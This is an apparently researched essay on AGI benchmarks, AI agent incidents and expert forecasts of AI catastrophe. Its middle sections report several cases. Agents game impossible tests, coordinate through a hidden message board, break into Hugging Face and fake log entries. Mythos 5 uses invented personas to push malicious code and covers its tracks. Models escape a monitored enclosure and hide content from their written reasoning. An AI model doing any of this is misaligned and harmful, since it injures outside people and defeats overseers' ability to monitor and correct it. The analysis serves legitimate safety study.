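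ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at all six levels of reasoning effort, even with reasoning turned off. In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With reasoning off, there was presumably little hidden reasoning to keep, so much of the gain probably came from a better record of the game.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which ARC Prize had tested in the standard harness. TNW, which had made the same comparison, points out that the fair one is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

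Later models have raised both scores. The table adds results from two articles in The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and from two reports on the newest models, Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and Faisal's (2026) *ARC Prize 2026*. Sol's 38.3% is OpenAI's own figure.

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
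|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which also allows companies to be compared on equal terms. But its co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, and rules out only software made for the benchmark. This distinction seems right. A person taking the test keeps her memory between moves, so it would be strange to deny it to a machine. But software written for particular games can fail on others. With a hand-made harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

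With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure because it thought even a successful AI would need to explore more. The median is easier to beat than the standard The Decoder described at launch, the second-best of ten first-time players, but a score near 100% would have been remarkable against either.

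It's less clear how far the skill extends beyond these games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would predict this kind of weakness, though the result concerns an older model and a single game.

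ARC Prize itself declined to call Astra an AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

### Longer and messier work

METR, the outside evaluator, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. The model's "time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

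If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours in about nine months and a working year of 2,000 hours in under two years, but nobody knows whether it will. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, and a model that fails half the time needs someone to check its work. Time horizons are therefore strong evidence about a model's performance in one area but weak evidence about the breadth of its abilities.

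In 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet on a more varied set of ten tasks. Marcus wins unless AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The AGI Society includes the list among its tests and counts eight successes as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI has made great progress on the proofs, as Astra's work on Navier–Stokes shows.

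The pass mark is odd, however, because it is well above a typical human's abilities. Three of the tasks require a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy discovery. Almost no one can do any of these, and a person who managed all the other tasks would score seven and fail.

Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, used a definition of AGI closer to ordinary work, under which an AI must be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. He asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before towns invited bids. It then read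 the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. However, he stopped the trial before the business opened, so he doesn't know whether Fable could have run it.

Fable also rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the next was a childish game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he complained. These were one user's trials of one model, but they suggest that the remaining gaps are in taste and judgement more than knowledge.

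Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. He thinks it is very intelligent but has very little wisdom, because it can solve extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what its user wanted, a weakness that puzzle-solving tests would not reveal.

### Doing without the term

In 2025, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues went further, arguing in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should give up AGI as its guiding aim. They write that the shared term gives a false impression that researchers agree on a goal, and that a vague goal encourages bad science because nobody can say what result would count against a claim. They argue that it also lets developers put off deciding what their systems should be able to do, and for whom. They want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many different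 ones, and let more people help choose them.

Marcus, too, doubts that AGI is the right goal for now. He told an audience at the Royal Society that his favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which does one specialised job in biology extremely well but can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a sonnet.

The events of 2026 show a possible drawback of this advice. A model that companies also sell for writing code and answering email could help prove the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to build a special machine for it. Breadth seems to be part of what makes these systems useful. But a developer can value breadth and still specify exactly which abilities a new model should have and how to test for them. Blili-Hamelin's criticism of vague goals therefore holds even if general models turn out to be the best way to reach specific ones.

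A model can be useful or dangerous without having every human ability. A hospital that buys software to read scans needs to know how often it misses a tumour, and a score of zero for hearing wouldn't matter. The agents in the Hugging Face incident needed to be good at hacking, and an AI that speeds up the development of its successors needs to be good at AI research, but neither has to understand a film. Some gaps in ability would make a model safer. A model that forgets everything between sessions would struggle to carry out a plan lasting months, though it could still do a lot of damage in an afternoon, and agents that keep notes have already begun to close that gap.

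## Whether today's systems show the predicted failures

People who argue that survival depends on alignment predict that capable AI agents will pursue goals nobody intended, gather whatever access helps them, and resist correction. Until the summer of 2026, researchers had mostly studied such behaviour in games and staged tests. That summer, two groups of agents attacked real companies and people, providing better evidence of how much of the prediction has come true.

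### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI restarted a series of cybersecurity tests called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that the company didn't intend to release.

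Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to break in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other in a software library they all used. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR's investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

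The agents had little to gain from breaking into Hugging Face. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they had read about the test online and believed that a grader would check how they got the data. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about it.

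One agent recognised that nobody had asked it to attack a real company and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. A few agents refused to take part, and some sabotaged the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, the agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets, one database and some internal passwords among what they reached. Hugging Face found no tampering in the software it had released to users. By July 19, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

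Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. They found many errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### Seeking access and resisting correction

Passwords and control of servers are useful for almost any goal, so the theory predicts that agents will collect them. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped choosing actions to help with their own task and were gathering access that might be useful to the group.

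The evidence that the agents resisted correction is weaker. OpenAI shut down an earlier message board in early July, by its own account as a side effect of repairing the library. Fortune describes the agents as persistent because they built a new one, but the agents that built it came from runs that started after the shutdown, so they probably weren't defending anything they knew about. This is only partly reassuring, because if new agents find the same trick within about a day, the habit probably comes from training, and erasing a message board won't remove it.

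The agents also didn't resist being switched off. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help the others. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some reported the loss to the board or decided to wait. Unlike Russell's coffee robot, which has to finish its errand alone, these agents had hundreds of colleagues who could finish their work. Their behaviour fits the idea that survival is only a means to an end, but it isn't direct evidence that AI will resist being switched off.

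At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, and all those Wijk and colleagues found were small trials. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated grader, not people. That makes their aim less sinister, but the same technique might also fool an investigator.

### Mythos 5 and the invented reviewers

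Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, during a test that asked agents to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see the most that the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

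In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

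AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor forbidden it. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The model might have thought that the people were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the scenario with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often concluded that the targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers then edited the model's notes to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 attacked just as often. When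 the researchers asked it directly, it often agreed that going ahead would harm someone real.

Honest confusion should produce mistakes in both directions, but Mythos 5 never wrongly argued that a target was real, and its errors always let it continue. The targets in the replays really were simulated, and the model may have detected this without writing it down, but the maintainer it attacked in July was real.

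Kumari describes Anthropic's own analysis in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. In replays from one point in the original transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, and three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time. The 83% is much higher than nine runs in 43, probably because the replays began when the model was already well on its way to the attack. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but it also thought the underlying failures might not be limited to hacking tests.

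### Whether newer models behave better

Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in these replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models realise they are being tested.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so a good score from it is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 of 100 staged runs and shows signs of suspicion in 90 of the 100. If all three failures came from the other ten, in which it suspected nothing, its failure rate without suspicion would be 30%, not 3%. Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that thinks the people in a test aren't real may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. A bad score therefore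 doesn't prove that it would do the same to a real person.

One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes staged tests that none of the models could reliably distinguish from real use. The paper still lists awareness of testing among its limitations. Newer models may also be better at recognizing tests.

Improvement hasn't been steady either. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. The attacks were simulated, and AISI had again turned off the filters. The test shows that a newer model from the same company can be worse in this respect, but not how often Astra behaves this way when customers use it.

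### Reasoning that monitors can't read

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down their plans at length, and investigators learned the agents' motives largely by reading those plans. Later models may not leave such a clear record. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

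*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes AISI tests in which models had to solve maths problems without writing out their working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use.

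In another staged test, models were asked to escape a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs overall, so if it refused equally often in every enclosure, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

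AISI tested an early version of the model with its safeguards off, and the model was following instructions when it escaped. The result is therefore evidence of the model's abilities more than of whether it would try to escape on its own. It still weakens any assurance that people would notice if a model did try.

### A warning, faulty rewards or carelessness

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. According to Wiblin's summary in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano thought the attack differed from a takeover attempt in that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Russell also sees the attack as a significant loss of control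 and warns that something similar could happen in financial markets.

The organisation of the attack supports them. Agents divided up the work, took orders from coordinators and achieved things that Wijk and colleagues doubt any one agent could have achieved alone. But the agents also got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and pursued a pointless goal for days. The two things Christiano found missing are defining features of a takeover, so the attack resembles one less closely than it seems to.

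A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI rewarded the wrong behaviour. It found that agents increasingly tried to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced these attempts. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the testing system, copied the original and earned a high reward. The agents also had no good way to report that a task was impossible. OpenAI compares their behaviour to that of a well-known AI from a decade ago, which learned to collect the same points repeatedly in a boat race and never finished.

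Other incidents fit this explanation even better. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that an outside firm mistakenly gave OpenAI's models internet access, and they broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in their test. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude attacked real systems after a similar mistake. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes one in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to quit. When it couldn't, it looked for another way to finish and hacked a stranger's computer.

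But these events can be harmful even if they are engineering faults. People who fear AI have long expected trouble to come from flawed rewards, and the boat did less damage than the agents mainly because it could only drive in circles. Repairs can also cause new faults. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects that this came from training meant to protect its models against malicious instructions.

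There is also a strong case that OpenAI was careless. It had monitors that read its models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI learned what had happened only after the attack was over.

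OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so this result may overstate how well the monitors would catch other attacks. OpenAI also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to break into its systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Both results support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that known methods would have prevented the attack.

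Haste for profit can't be the whole explanation, though, because AISI, a government body with nothing to sell, made similar mistakes, including running its tests without live monitoring. Pinsent Masons mentions a harsher theory, that the incidents were publicity stunts. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

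All three explanations can be true at once. Flawed rewards can make agents inclined to cheat, carelessness can give them the chance, and the cheating that results can still be a warning about stronger systems. The table lists findings that would help show which explanation best predicts what happens next.

| Possible finding | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Rewarding agents for reporting impossible tasks stops the misconduct, even in unfamiliar work | Faulty rewards |
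| Incidents happen only where developers left known safeguards off | Carelessness |
| After training against misconduct, agents hide it better | A warning |
| Agents gather access or avoid shutdown when neither helps with their task | A warning, and a more serious one |

METR wants companies to log such incidents and let investigators examine the "motives" behind the worst of them, according to The Decoder. This would help with the last two rows, which depend as much on why an agent acted as on what it did.

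### From a hacked company to extinction

The events of 2026 bear on some steps of the argument for catastrophe much more than on others. Someone who reads that 700 agents collected passwords might reasonably raise Carlsmith's 40% estimate for the premise about the difficulty of alignment, but the 100-fold drop under ordinary product settings is a reason to raise it less.

The incidents are poor evidence about his next two premises, which concern enormous damage and a permanent takeover. Hugging Face locked the agents out within days, and one careful maintainer defeated Mythos 5. But these agents weren't trying to defeat humanity, so the incidents don't show how well people would do against agents that were.

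The argument from these incidents to extinction therefore depends on a forecast about systems that don't exist yet. Those systems would have to be far more capable than today's and pursue a goal that people stood in the way of. Christiano expects the far greater capability soon, as AI takes over AI research. On goals, the important question is whether agents that will hack a company for a test score would do something much worse for a larger gain. OpenAI and METR did not cover that question in the August investigation.

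## How likely experts think catastrophe is

People who want to know how dangerous a future AI system would be often ask experts to guess, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. Surveys collect quick answers from thousands of AI researchers. Forecasting panels involve fewer people, who spend longer on each question and explain their reasoning.

### What AI researchers answer

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known survey since 2016. It published the newest results in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

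Respondents to one question gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". When AI Impacts combined this question with two similar ones, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Readers can easily confuse the median with the mean. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total divided by five, 17.6%. If the most worried researcher moves from 60% to 95%, the mean rises to 24.6% and the median stays at 5%. It would be wrong to report that the typical researcher in the original example sees an 18% risk, because three of the five answered 5% or less.

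In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That goes a little too far. If three-quarters of researchers gave at least 1%, most of them agree that the risk is not negligible.

The 2023 survey, led by Katja Grace, had 2,778 respondents and a 15% response rate. Its median on the same question was 5% and its mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled in about a year, while the mean rose by only two points. Because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, a small change of opinion near the middle can move the median from one to the other. The mean is probably the better guide, and it suggests that researchers became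 only slightly more worried.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents, chosen at random, a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the figure for AI advances in general. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity.

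Researchers' answers about dates are also inconsistent. In 2023, they thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Their date for when machines could take over every occupation was 69 years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In the newest survey, they were still 56 years apart, at 2042 and 2098.

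AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses the most extreme case, another group's experiment in which people first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the same form. Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those from respondents who haven't.

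Critics also suspect that worried people are more likely to take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that a few activists didn't produce the result, but we still don't know what the people who never replied think. In the newest survey, the 51% who put the chance at 10% or higher were about 760 people, less than 4% of those invited.

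Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in an earlier round of the survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey encourages "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction and how much for people surviving but disempowered.

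In October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the news site Cybernews ran a smaller survey of 103 AI researchers, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Respondents rated plausibility rather than probability, so their answers don't show whether the attack changed anyone's estimate.

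### Experts against trained forecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts on threats to humanity and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting things like elections and wars. The AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but the gap barely narrowed.

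The institute tried again in the spring of 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes this as an attempt to find out why the two groups disagreed.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert puts it at 20%, and both then see evidence that is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By the rules of probability, the sceptic should move to 0.3% and the expert to 43%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but they are now further apart in percentage points.

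To close the gap, an argument would have to change people's starting estimates, which depend on what they compare AI with. People who compare it with past technologies find none that wiped out humanity, while those who compare it with the arrival of humans find that many other species went extinct. Neither comparison is close enough to AI to settle the matter. Superforecasters usually improve by learning that they were wrong, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to help them.

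In 2025 the institute launched a regular panel with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, the same threshold the tournament had used. The table gives the medians from the tournament and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

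| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Expert panel, 2026, overall | 0.3% | 2% | – |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's overall figure for 2050 is less than half of what the tournament's experts gave, even though AI had advanced greatly in between. The most likely reason is that the institute asked different people. "Rapid" progress means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. For anyone who now expects that, the relevant figure is 5%, not 2%. The panel answered before the Hugging Face attack.

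*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by MIT and the University of Queensland, reported much higher estimates. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. After three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. Neil Thompson of MIT said people would consider such odds intolerable in aviation or nuclear power, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

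Most of the difference from the panel's 0.3% comes from how the two studies define "catastrophic". The Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or some comparable harm, while the panel's was more than 800 million deaths. Americans alone reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so AI could plausibly cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone. The panel's experts also think smaller disasters are likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The Delphi study's 18 risks overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added together.

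Researchers have also started asking AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe.) These models learned from text in which people argue about these percentages, so their agreement with human researchers is weak evidence that the researchers are right.

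### Whom the surveys ask

*Views on AI Existential Risk* surveyed the audience at a public Harvard event on the dangers of AI, using nearly the same question as AI Impacts. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, and any survey has this problem to some degree.

Survey results also depend on where respondents work. AI Impacts finds people through their publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less, so their staff are probably under-represented. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall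 far short of company leaders' warnings about superintelligence.

Company staff probably know something that outsiders don't, and people who expect superintelligence are probably keener to work at AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees, one of whom put the chance of extinction at about 50%. The organisers admit that they found people through their own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

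It's also unclear what makes someone an expert on this subject. In an earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found that many skilled AI researchers had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Researchers who have never encountered the argument about instrumental convergence can't have weighed it. But people who know it well may already have been worried, like Anthropic's alignment staff. A forecast of extinction also depends on how governments, armies and hospitals would respond, and publishing at an AI conference doesn't qualify someone to judge that.

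Answers vary somewhat with where respondents studied and with their sex. AI Impacts found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply to its 2023 survey and had a higher median estimate of the risk. Women were also less likely to reply, and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Surveys of published researchers leave out nearly everyone who labels data or lives next to a data center, and few of those people have been asked what they would count as a catastrophe.

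Even among AI researchers, extinction isn't the main worry. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. These results are consistent with a 10% median, since a person can think there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster and still worry more about something that is already happening.

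### What the public thinks

In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said it was somewhat or very likely, and 63% said the same about AI escaping human control.

This makes the public sound much more frightened than the experts, but the Forecasting Research Institute found the reverse when it asked both groups for probabilities. The public gave a 35% chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. It would be odd to think AI will probably destroy humanity but probably won't cause a much smaller disaster. Many people who call extinction "somewhat likely" may mean only that they can imagine it.

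Attitudes also vary by region. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* summarises a Stanford report in which people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore are the most optimistic about AI. Only Australians and Indians are more nervous than Americans. These results concern AI in general, so people who like what AI does today could still fear what comes later.

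The American public is also less hopeful about AI than experts are. In a Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. Pew defined experts as people living in the United States who worked on AI and had written or presented something for an AI conference. Experts who make their living from AI have an obvious incentive to view it favorably.

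### Whether these percentages should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they republished in 2026, they object to treating a guess as if it came from a tested method. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

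Most risk estimates rely on a record of similar events, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer can price a driver's policy because thousands of similar drivers have had accidents. No country had ever left the euro, but such an exit would resemble other broken agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to base an estimate on. Past extinctions of animal species, for instance, don't help estimate how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

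Forecasters can use a good theory in place of past cases. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the risk from asteroids partly because they know how rocks move through space. But there is no accepted theory of how superintelligent machines would behave or how societies would react to them.

That leaves the forecaster's personal judgement, which people normally assess by its track record. But a track record is nearly useless for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the first will have given that outcome about a 90% chance and the second about 99%. The decade therefore hardly helps to choose between them, even though one thinks the yearly risk is ten times higher. If the catastrophe did happen, there might be no one left to compare the forecasts.

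Forecasters can build a track record on questions that are settled sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for tests related to AI research. The expert panel did less well on mathematics. In 2026, AI solved, or substantially helped to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions with a million-dollar reward for each. The panel's median member had given a 60% chance of this happening by 2040, and a quarter of the experts had given 30% or less. Even if forecasters knew how fast AI would improve, they still wouldn't know how it would affect people. Harford suggests that they might learn something about larger AI disasters from smaller ones, which can be counted.

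Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation that doesn't depend on controversial beliefs, and that "an expert said 10%" isn't one. This is a strong argument against a law based only on that number, but a weaker one against a law based on reasons people can inspect, such as the Hugging Face attack.

AI Impacts replies that governments can't avoid guessing how large the danger is, since any policy on AI assumes some answer. It agrees that its respondents' figures are rough and says they should prompt more careful study before anyone acts on the exact numbers. Even if the 10% figure is inaccurate, the survey disproves the claim that nobody in the field is worried.

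### An example of expected loss

The panel's experts estimated a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity, or at least 820 million people, by 2050. Multiplying that probability by the number of deaths gives an expected loss of at least 16.4 million lives.

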